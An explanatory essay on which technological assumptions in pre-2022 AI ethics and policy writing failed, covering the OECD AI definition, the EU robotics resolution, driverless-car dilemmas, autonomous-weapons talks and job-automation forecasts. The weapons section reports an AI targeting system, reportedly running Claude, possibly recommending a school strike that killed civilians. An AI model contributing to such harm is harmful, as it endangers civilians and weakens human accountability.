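# Which technological assumptions in AI ethics and policy writing before 2022 failed

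## What counts as a failed technological assumption

A technological assumption is something that must be true of a technology for a rule, forecast or argument about it to work, whether or not it is stated. For example, a law that requires lenders to test their credit-scoring software for bias works only if the software does one job that a tester can examine. Lawmakers rarely state this assumption because it was obvious for most of the history of such software.

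Before 2022, much of the writing on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) relied on assumptions based on the AI of the time. Governments, companies and academics were thinking of programs that scored loan applicants, recommended videos, steered cars or played board games when they drafted principles, bills, job forecasts and safety arguments. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work differently, and their spread made some of those assumptions false. A reader needs a rough idea of how developers build each kind of system to judge which assumptions failed and whether the writers could have known better.

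### Two ways of building an AI system

Suppose a bank wants software that judges loan applications. Its developers gather records of past loans and label each one "repaid" or "not repaid". They then train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The program is a formula with adjustable numbers. It assigns a label to each record, and a training procedure shifts the numbers a little so that later outputs come closer to the correct labels. To check whether the classifier works on new applicants, the developers test it on labeled records they kept out of the training.

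This is task-specific AI, which its makers build and test for one defined task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why it suits regulators well. The task makes it obvious what to test. Testers can specify in advance which inputs the system will meet, and others can reproduce the result with the same data and measures. A company that wants to screen tenants instead of borrowers usually builds a new system from new records.

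Developers first train a large language model to guess the next word in passages from a huge body of text, rather than to do a specific task such as translation. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct word more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct word. OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 this way on 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which attributes the useful skills that result to the demonstrations of many tasks already present in varied text. For instance, some web pages print an English sentence and then its French translation. A model that predicts such pages well has acquired some ability to translate, and a user can draw on it by typing an English sentence followed by "In French:".

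In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took this further with GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. Developers at the time usually fine-tuned a trained language model, which meant training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. The researchers gave GPT-3 no further training. They gave it an instruction in ordinary English, either alone, with one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score equalled or beat that of every fine-tuned model that had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did poorly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension.

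Only the typed text changed, while the numbers inside the model stayed the same. A language model's user can therefore choose its task after training by describing it in a sentence, whereas a classifier's developer has to choose the task before training. Developers later made this easier by training models further to follow instructions, as OpenAI (2022) did with InstructGPT, a model closely related to ChatGPT. General-purpose AI is a model that its makers did not build for one task and that people can direct to many tasks with instructions in ordinary language. Large language models are the main kind. Wang and colleagues keep the label even for a model later fine-tuned for a single job, partly because the people who built the original may not know what that job is.

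### What authors could have known, and when

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Anyone following the field could then know that one model, trained only to predict words, could do some translation, summarisation and question answering without being trained for those tasks, though not yet that such a model would do them well. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 fell far short of the best specialised systems on those tasks, needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In the same announcement, OpenAI listed writing assistants and better dialogue agents among the expected uses. It withheld the full model because it feared misuse.

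The GPT-3 paper followed in May 2020, and its main finding soon reached the sort of report that policymakers read. In March 2021 the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, described GPT-3 as able to perform tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, in some cases better than models trained specifically for them. Writing as if every system had one task was accurate in 2017, but an author who did so in 2021 was overlooking published evidence.

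OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Much of the novelty was that people could now give a capable model a task themselves, without going through an employer, hospital or bank.

In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. General-purpose models answer questions, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and work as agents on software jobs that would often take a skilled person a day or more. Task-specific systems are also still in use.

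### Failures of other kinds

A technological assumption failed if a proposed rule would have worked had AI stayed the same and everyone complied, but does not work in practice. This test excludes the many older writings on AI that disappointed for reasons unrelated to changes in the technology.

A failed forecast is different from a failed assumption. An economist who predicted in 2017 that half of all lorries would drive themselves by 2025 made an explicit claim about the future, which readers could check when the date arrived. The assumption is whatever the economist relied on to make that forecast, perhaps that software able to drive on a motorway would need only more data to drive in a town. A forecast may come true by luck even if its assumption is false, or miss its date even if its assumption is sound. When a forecast did fail, it is useful to identify the belief about the technology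 behind it.

Disagreements over values also don't count as failed technological assumptions. Two lawmakers may agree on everything about how a loan classifier works and still disagree over whether fairness means equal approval rates for two groups or equal error rates, and no new model will settle that. Failures of enforcement don't count either. If a city orders companies to audit their hiring software but never checks whether they do, the rule fails even though the drafters were right about the software.

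An assumption can also fail for some AI systems and hold for others. Lenders still score borrowers with classifiers, for example, and a testing rule written for classifiers still works on them. An assumption therefore counts as failed if it stopped holding for some of the systems that a provision based on it needs to cover, even if the provision remains useful.

### Embodiment, single task, deployment

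Three assumptions recur in the writing of the period. One, the embodiment assumption, is that the AI systems that matter will act through physical machines such as robots, cars or weapons. Language models act through text and other software, so rules about safe distances or emergency brakes do not apply to them.

The single-task assumption is that each system has one task, by which people can classify and test it. The deployment assumption, in its usual form, is that AI reaches people through an institution that buys a system for a stated use. Problems with both assumptions appeared in a framework finished months before ChatGPT's release. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, designed the framework to give policymakers a common way to describe AI systems (OECD, 2022). Its long questionnaire asks which industry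 uses the system, for which business function, on what data, and with how much autonomy. In 2021 the OECD tested the questions on the public, and 151 people completed a full classification of one of seven sample systems. Their answers agreed most for narrow systems, such as a credit scorer or a program that plays the board game Go, and less for broader ones, such as a voice assistant. The OECD concluded that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems.

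Experts then applied the questionnaire to GPT-3. They called it a general-purpose system that could in theory serve any sector of the economy, and noted that a creative-writing tool built on it would need different treatment from one that gives medical advice. But they filled in the form only for creative writing, with entries that included narrow deployment, low autonomy and no effect on critical services. They put "Any" for business function and "TBD" for methods of evaluation. The launch slides, the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), carry a warning that nearly all the answers for GPT-3 depend on the application. The people responsible recognized the problem but had no way to describe a system whose use nobody had yet chosen.

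The questions about industry and business function also make sense only if an organisation deploys the system. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash and then about a dispute with a landlord isn't using it within any industry. Wang and colleagues explain how this affects responsibility. The maker of a task-specific system often builds it with the customer, so both can foresee the harms, whereas the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses.

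These assumptions can fail separately. If a bank buys a tool built on a language model for one stated purpose, the deployment assumption holds for the tool, even though the model inside it has no single task.

### The test

Five steps show whether an assumption failed in a given text, and how much blame its authors deserve.

1. Quote the provision, so that the discussion concerns what the authors wrote and not a general impression of it.
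2. State what must be true of the technology for the provision to work.
3. Check what the authors could have known on the date they finished.
4. See what happened to the technology and to the people who tried to apply the provision.
5. See what a later revision changed, and what the revisers left alone.

Some analyses are durable, meaning they still give correct and specific guidance after the technology has changed. The guidance has to be specific because a principle such as "AI should benefit humanity" can never turn out wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

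### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system illustrates the test. In May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing "real or virtual environments".

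The definition serves only to mark out what the Recommendation covers. It works if people set the objectives of every system that governments care about, and if everything such systems produce counts as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A credit scorer fits easily. GPT-2 technically fits too, because people set its objective, predicting the next word, and its output is a string of predictions. But a government official who read that description would not guess that the system writes news articles. The definition does not assume embodiment, because the word "virtual" includes software with no body.

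A group of more than 50 experts met four times to do the preparatory work, the last time in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. The responsible OECD committee approved the draft on 14 and 15 March. That left about four weeks to rewrite the definition around language models, based on an account of a mediocre model that outsiders could not fully examine. It would be harsh to call the failure to do so an oversight. The drafters also conceded in the preamble that future applications of AI "may be hard to foresee".

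After the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. The OECD (2024) told its governing council that the revision was meant to keep the definition technically accurate given developments such as generative AI, which produces text, images or video. The EU AI Act soon adopted the new wording.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
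| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | no wording | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | the same, with "content" added |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Variation between systems | "autonomy" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

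The change to the objectives bears most directly on language models. In a post explaining the edits, the OECD named ChatGPT as a system whose objectives no one programmed explicitly. It acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. A longer OECD commentary, *What is AI?*, adds that when objectives are implicit in training data, the engineer may not know what they are, whereas the 2019 wording suggested that somebody could list them. The OECD also had older kinds of system in mind. Its other example is a self-driving system that follows traffic rules without representing their purpose of protecting lives, and engineers had been building such systems for years. Although the OECD struck out "human-defined", it still meant to hold people responsible,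 and the commentary maintains that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who began its development.

The OECD also added "content" to its list of AI outputs to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, while noting that content is technically a subset of the outputs already listed. By that account, the old definition already covered ChatGPT, and the edit only made this clearer. Legislators elsewhere have added the same word, but New Mexico's HB 60 shows that a bill can update its definition of AI and still impose duties that assume a single-task system. As Wang and colleagues point out, the bill includes "content" among the outputs of AI and then requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" that produced an output. Those factors might be income and payment history for a loan classifier, but it is hard to say what they would be for a language model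 trained on a large part of the web.

The remaining edits are mostly minor technical changes to the wording. The OECD added "infers" to stress the role of input, giving the example of a network that recognises objects in pictures. It replaced "real" with "physical" to match other international texts, and because virtual environments are real in their own way.

The OECD's concept of "adaptiveness" only partly covers general-purpose AI. Its examples are music recommenders and speech recognisers that adjust to one person. The OECD had a good reason to care about these systems, because if a system goes on learning after release, assurances about its safety at release may no longer hold. The concept also covers language models that some companies retrain after release. But it doesn't cover the ordinary case, in which a language model can be used for a task it wasn't tested on without learning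 anything. When a user switches it from poetry to tax advice, only the instruction changes and the model's weights stay the same, as in the GPT-3 experiments.

None of the 2023 edits deals with how many tasks a system can do. The OECD came closer in a second revision, in May 2024, which changed other parts of the text. The Recommendation now lists adapting existing models "to specific tasks" among the stages of a system's life, and it asks for safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose". The 2019 version already asked that systems stay safe under "foreseeable use or misuse", and the 2024 version keeps those words.

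On this evidence, the assumption in the definition weakened but did not fail. The old wording still covered language models, but it described them badly. The OECD judged the Recommendation still "fit for purpose overall", though it was assessing its own work. The definition survived partly because it committed the OECD to so little. Such breadth is reasonable in a clause that only sets a document's scope, but the duties that other authors based on similar definitions were at greater risk of failing.

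### Hindsight

Knowing what happened after ChatGPT's release distorts how people read these earlier texts. Readers may see failures of foresight everywhere, and treat someone drafting in early 2019 as if they could have known about the events of 2022. Fixing the date of a text and listing what was public by then guards against this. It also helps to work out what a provision assumes before looking at what happened, because the reader is then less likely to pick out only the assumption that later failed, or to invent one.

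Hindsight can also make a text look more prescient than it was. The OECD's background note to the 2019 Recommendation calls AI a "general-purpose technology", which is the economists' term for a technology that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. The note goes on to list sectors from finance to transport. A thousand separate task-specific systems would fit that definition, so the phrase is not a prediction about any single model. A reader in 2026 could mistake it for an early prediction of general-purpose models unless they ask what must be true for a provision to work.

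A later revision helps because it records what the responsible institution thought needed changing. But institutions also revise for diplomatic reasons, as the switch from "real" to "physical" shows, and they leave faults in place when reopening a text would be too difficult. An edit is a reason to look for a failed assumption, but its stated grounds need checking against the technology each time.

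## Rules written for robots, driverless cars and autonomous weapons

The OECD's 2019 definition of AI covered software with no body by including "virtual environments". Two years earlier, the European Parliament had made a body one of the defining features of the machines it wanted to regulate. Researchers who studied the ethics of driverless cars and diplomats who discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) had similar machines in mind. Each machine moves through the physical world, decides something on its own, and may kill somebody. Such machines exist, but much of the AI developed later is nothing like them.

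### The European Parliament's smart robot

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, dealt with who should pay when a robot causes damage. It was not legally binding. Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, so it used the resolution to ask the European Commission, which can, for a directive covering developments in robotics and AI "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years". ChatGPT was released within that period, less than six years after the resolution.

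Parliament asked the Commission to define smart robots with five characteristics in mind. A smart robot:

- becomes autonomous through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data;
- learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion);
- has "at least a minor physical support";
- adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment;
- is not alive in the biological sense.

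A language model in a data centre exchanges data with its users, adapts its answers to what they type, and is not alive. Only the physical criterion excludes it. If the server counted as a physical support, the criterion would exclude no program, because every program runs on a computer.

The members had reasons to think about physical robots. They cited robot sales, which had grown by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014 and by 29% in 2014 alone, mostly because of demand from makers of car parts and electronics. They had also chosen to start with civil liability, where the familiar cases involve injured people and broken property.

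Parliament's main proposals were a register, off switches, compulsory insurance and, possibly, legal personhood. All of them are easiest to apply when someone can identify an individual robot. That is hard with a large language model, because the company that offers it stores the model as a file of numbers and loads copies of that file onto many servers. Each copy can serve many people at once, and the company starts and stops copies as demand changes. Two replies in the same conversation may come from different copies, but nobody notices because the numbers are identical.

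**Registration.** Parliament wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, at least for categories that needed one. Under one option, each robot would have an individual number that anyone dealing with it could use to look up who had paid into its compensation fund and the limits of the fund's liability. A register of running copies of AI models would be out of date within minutes. A register of the models themselves is feasible because there are far fewer of them, and each entry could name the company responsible. But it would reveal little about risk, because the same entry would cover a homework helper and a program that negotiates debts. To assess risk, a regulator would have to register each business use of a model, which is a different scheme from the one Parliament described.

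**Off switches** appear only in an annex, in a model licence under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". A factory worker can press a red button on a robot arm. With a hosted chatbot, the user can close the window, and the company can block an account or withdraw the model from everyone. But a person harmed by the chatbot may have no access to any of these controls, for example when a stranger uses it to defame them. If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can switch off all the copies.

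**Compulsory insurance.** Parliament modelled its scheme on car insurance and added a fund for damage that no policy covered. Insurers can price car cover because accidents mostly happen one at a time, to vehicles that all do roughly the same thing. A flaw in a language model is present in every copy, so it could produce thousands of claims in the same week, and the insurer can't know in advance what people will use the model for. Robots that share software could also produce many claims at once. Insurance still suits language models better than the register or the switch does, because an insurer can cover the company instead of the machine. The premium would then depend on the company's sales and safeguards.

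Parliament cautiously put forward the resolution's most striking idea, that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The idea appears last in a list of six options that the Commission should "explore, analyse and consider". Parliament also maintained in the resolution that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

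A legal person does not need a body, since a company has none. A court needs one identifiable party with assets that it can seize. A robot's casing marks where that party begins and ends, but a language model offers several candidates for the party. If each running copy were a person, it would cease to exist when the server stopped, and thousands of identical copies would owe nothing for what it had done. If the stored file were the person, it would answer for millions of unrelated acts on behalf of strangers. A legislature could instead register a particular software agent with its own name, memory and bank account, much as it registers a company. That would work, but registration would create the individual, whereas Parliament expected the individuals to exist already.

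Debate about legal personhood has returned in recent years, this time for software with no body. Parts of the resolution fit that debate well. The members considered extending electronic personality to cases where robots "interact with third parties independently". They also worried about machines that choose a business partner, negotiate a contract and conclude it, which a software agent can do without a body.

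So the members knew in 2017 that software could matter without a body. Their recitals, the paragraphs that give the reasons for a resolution, also mention "bots" and the effect of algorithmic decisions on consumers and courts. The physical criterion was too narrow for these concerns, though it would be unfair to expect Parliament to have foreseen a general-purpose language model two years before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The members could have limited the criterion to the rules that needed it, such as those for robots on public roads.

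Two further assumptions in the resolution have held up poorly. The model licence for users reflects the single-task assumption, since it entitles them to rely on a robot only for the jobs its designers explicitly built it to do. Parliament also thought that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the length of a robot's training. That suits an owner who teaches a robot its duties at home, but the developer of a language model does nearly all of the training before release and, as Wang and colleagues observed, often cannot foresee how the model will be used.

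Two other provisions apply to chatbots if one replaces the word "robot". Designers should make sure that people can tell when they are dealing with a robot, and the members asked for special attention to emotional attachment, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities. The members also complained that the EU's 1985 product liability directive was too weak for machines that learn. That complaint remained relevant without the physical criterion, since the EU replaced the directive in 2024 with one that treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud.

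### The Moral Machine and the German rules

Parliament thought the car industry needed common rules most urgently. Philosophers and psychologists also studied driverless cars, and mainly asked whom a car should save if it cannot save everyone.

The largest study of that question grew out of a website, the Moral Machine, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In one example, the car stays on course and kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerves and kills its three passengers, one of them a boy. The visitor clicked on the better outcome and moved on to the next dilemma, 13 in a session. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. More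 than two million people had taken part, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*

"The Moral Machine Experiment" measured the separate effects of nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were inside or outside the car, and whether the car had to swerve. An ordinary survey can vary one or two such factors. The website drew most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possible combinations, so that each factor varied independently of the others. The researchers could then calculate how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other for each factor, averaged over the other factors. For age the difference was 0.49. Since every dilemma spared exactly one side, people saved the younger side about three times in four.

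The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied by country, and a statistical grouping of 130 countries produced a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). People in countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

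Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. But the patterns across countries match earlier research on cultural differences, so the answers are unlikely to be just noise from people playing a game.

In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued what Awad and colleagues described as the first and only official guidelines for the ethical choices of driverless cars. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, which matches public opinion. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and forbids any distinction by personal features such as age. The ban on considering age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues expected a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrificed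 a child, but they did not conclude that Germany should change the rule.

The German prohibition, Rule 9, requires much less of the technology than the public's preference for saving children. A car that favours children must tell a child from a small adult within a fraction of a second and predict who will die on each path. Rule 9 only requires the car to ignore age when choosing between victims, so it would work for both crude and very capable cars. The car may still use age to predict movement, since a child is more likely to run into the road.

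### Do driverless cars face dilemmas?

In the website's scenarios, the car knows with certainty who everyone is and what will happen to them. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of autonomous systems, objected in *The folly of trolleys* (2018) that real vehicles never have such knowledge. The title refers to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one worker instead of five.

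Roff expected driverless cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. It works roughly like this. The car cannot see the true state of the road, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the road might be in. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. Each action brings a reward or a cost, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

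$$E[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on, while $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the car's camera picks up a shape by the kerb at dusk. The software assigns a 95% probability to a rubbish bag and 5% to a child. Braking hard carries a small risk that the vehicle behind will hit the car, so the car slows a little. A tenth of a second later, a new image raises the probability of a child to 40%, and the car brakes hard. It has made a series of small choices, each with better information than the last, without ever choosing between two certain deaths.

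On this account, the morally important decisions are the engineers' choices of numbers, such as how heavily to penalize hitting a pedestrian compared with jolting a passenger. Roff thought the public should question engineers about those numbers and about safety thresholds, instead of expecting a car to solve a puzzle in moral philosophy. Her argument applies to any vehicle that acts repeatedly under uncertainty, even if it doesn't use the exact model she described.

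Roff also saw a difficulty with training. A learning system would have to encounter trolley-like situations hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, and somebody would have to specify the right answer each time. Philosophers disagree about what that answer is. Surveys can show which answer people prefer, but Roff did not accept that popularity makes an answer right.

The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose argument Roff reports, defended the thought experiments by saying that they need not be realistic, because their purpose is to isolate a question of principle, such as whether the number of lives at stake matters or whether killing is worse than letting die. He added that a human driver has only an instant to react, while programmers have time to get the decision right and so bear more responsibility for the outcome. Awad and colleagues argued that society needs an agreed answer however rare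 the dilemmas turn out to be.

Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine researchers, gave a better reply in an interview with Inside Science. A car has to drive a little closer to the cyclist in its lane or a little closer to the oncoming traffic. Nearly every time, nothing happens, but over millions or billions of such situations, one position leads to more dead cyclists and the other to more dead passengers. Shariff and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

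This reply accepts Roff's description of the technology and still finds a moral question in it, but it is a weaker defence of the data. Visitors to the website judged cases in which people they could see were certain to die, and they might judge a tiny shift in risk among strangers differently. Lane position also has nothing to do with most of the nine factors, because a car cannot keep its distance from the elderly in general. It mainly affects whether the victims are inside or outside the car, and the public's preference on that factor was weak.

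The assumption of certainty was already false in 2018. Awad and colleagues wrote in the paper itself that it was "technologically unrealistic" but kept the project manageable. Since no later development made it false, it isn't a failed technological assumption in the sense used here. The larger ambition of offering the three strongest preferences as building blocks for a "universal machine ethics" did age badly. Edmond Awad's example beyond cars was the robot caregiver, which might have to trade safety against privacy and autonomy. A chatbot faces that trade-off whenever a lonely or confused person confides in it, and a ranking of whom a car should spare gives it no guidance. Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, though, so the narrower question of how to share out risk on the road is more practical than it was in 2018.

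### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

Awad and colleagues expected that machines would soon decide on their own who lives and who dies, in everyday transport rather than in "a distant theatre of military operations". Diplomats had been preparing for the military case since 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group has done the work since then. Its 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) restated, was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", which does not commit any state to a treaty.

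The group's draft deals with systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, as ThePrint reported in March 2026, and its proposed safeguard is "context appropriate human judgment and control". This covers the dangerous uses of AI in war only if the danger comes mainly from the absence of a person at the moment of attack. The draft appears not to cover software that proposes a target to an officer, who then approves the strike.

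Militaries showed early on that they wanted such software. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out objects in drone footage for human analysts. That was only a year after the last informal meeting of experts, and long before anyone drafted the present text.

Its successor, the Maven Smart System, runs on software from Palantir and combines intelligence and command. The United States used the system in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that over 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day averaged at least one target every minute and a half. Many officers can review targets in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor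 interviewed, described the time for review as "exceedingly small" and expected mistakes as a result.

On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts differ slightly. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explained that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's summary of the findings, which lists reliance on Maven as one contributing cause alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

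People disagree about what the software did. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

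Bloomberg's report and Petraeus's belief can both be true if a program proposed the school as a target and an officer approved it. The human approval, which Petraeus stressed, would then also put the strike outside the draft in Geneva. We don't know how much the AI added to the error. An outdated record can mislead an officer who has no AI, and O'Connor recalls that in 1988, long before such tools, an overwhelmed crew on a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error. He cared more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides.

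The diplomats were still right that the weapons they discussed would arrive. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, lists autonomous weapons as already in use in Ukraine. It treats the American systems in Iran separately, as "military AI more broadly". Armed drones that choose their own targets need rules whatever happens with targeting software. The draft is therefore incomplete, and its central idea, human judgment, would be useful well beyond the machines it names.

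The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to open negotiations on binding law. On 20 November the conference instead extended the drafting work to 2028 and left the expert group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Governments that want the text to cover a case like Minab will have to apply the duty of human judgment to the decision to strike, whether a machine or an officer makes it.

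## Forecasts of which jobs AI would take first

The best-known economic forecast of which work machines could do is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. It estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over driving, factory work and clerical work first, and creative and social work much later. Language models can now write, converse and program, but no machine in use can repair a burst pipe under a sink.

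### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists used to divide work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, which nobody understood well enough to write down as rules. Computers could do only the routine ones. In 2003 a leading paper in this tradition gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task. Ten years later, software that learned from data could do much of it. Frey and Osborne concluded that engineers could automate almost any task if they had enough data, except where one of three "engineering bottlenecks" stood in the way:

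- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots were unreliable at handling irregular objects in cluttered places.
- **Creative intelligence.** A program can easily produce something new, but nobody could state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to encode it.
- **Social intelligence.** Negotiation, persuasion and care rely on common sense that people find hard to put into words.

They thought jobs with much of this kind of work would be safe for the next decade or two. The calculation then had five steps.

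1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs, from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers do and which abilities they need.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations about which they felt most confident. They labelled an occupation 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
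3. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
4. They trained a classifier on the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for all 702.
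5. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 0.7, and added up the people who worked in such occupations. These made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

The classifier resembles the one for loan applicants, with occupations in place of borrowers. It calculates a score $f$ from the nine ratings, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, and then converts the score into a probability:

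$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, roughly what an occupation unlike any of the 70 would get. A score of 1.2 gives about 77%, and −3 gives about 5%.

The classifier gave dishwashers a 77% probability of automation. The researchers had labelled the occupation 1, meaning automatable, and it requires little social intelligence. Because 77% is above the cut-off, every dishwashing job in the country counts towards the 47% of US jobs classed as high-risk. Mathematicians, whom the researchers had not labelled, got 4.7%. That estimate was based only on the occupation's nine ratings, which evidently resembled those of occupations labelled 0, including physicists and civil engineers. Frey and Osborne attributed the low figures for scientists to the creativity their work demands, citing the mathematician's job of developing new principles.

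Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the nine ratings can reproduce the researchers' judgments, but not that the judgments were right, because they were about automation that had not happened yet.

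The classifier's results also contradicted some of the labels. The researchers had judged that machines could not do a waiter's whole job, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of automation, so they count towards the 47%. Drivers of light trucks, whom the researchers had labelled 1, got 69% and just missed the cut-off. Frey and Osborne regarded this as a strength, since they treated the labels as rough measurements that the overall pattern could correct. But the researchers had read descriptions of waiters' work, and the classifier's nine variables may omit the details that led them to their judgement.

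Frey and Osborne wrote that 47% of jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. Many people later took the figure as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear.

### What had to be true

The ranking works only if the nine ratings track how hard a job is to automate. A need for originality or persuasion, for example, must make a job hard to automate throughout the forecast period.

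This belief was sensible in 2013. Frey and Osborne pointed to the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with a program and a person and tried to tell them apart. The programs kept failing to pass as human, even though the contest reduced social interaction to plain text, and no language model of the time gave reason to expect them to succeed.

The labelling question also reflected a form of the single-task assumption. The researchers asked whether someone could specify a job's tasks well enough for a machine to perform them, which is the right question about task-specific AI. But language model developers do not have to define what makes a good joke or a tactful letter, because the training text and people's ratings supply examples of both.

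Frey and Osborne came close to seeing this possibility. They wrote that a computer could make a subtle joke, given a database as rich as human knowledge and a way to benchmark the joke's subtlety. They also wrote that large collections of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to order, and that much of a software engineer's work might soon be computerisable. Yet their model gave software application developers a 4.2% probability of computerisation, slightly below mathematicians. The nine ratings it used covered what programming demands of a person but not how much code was available to learn from.

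### How the order changed

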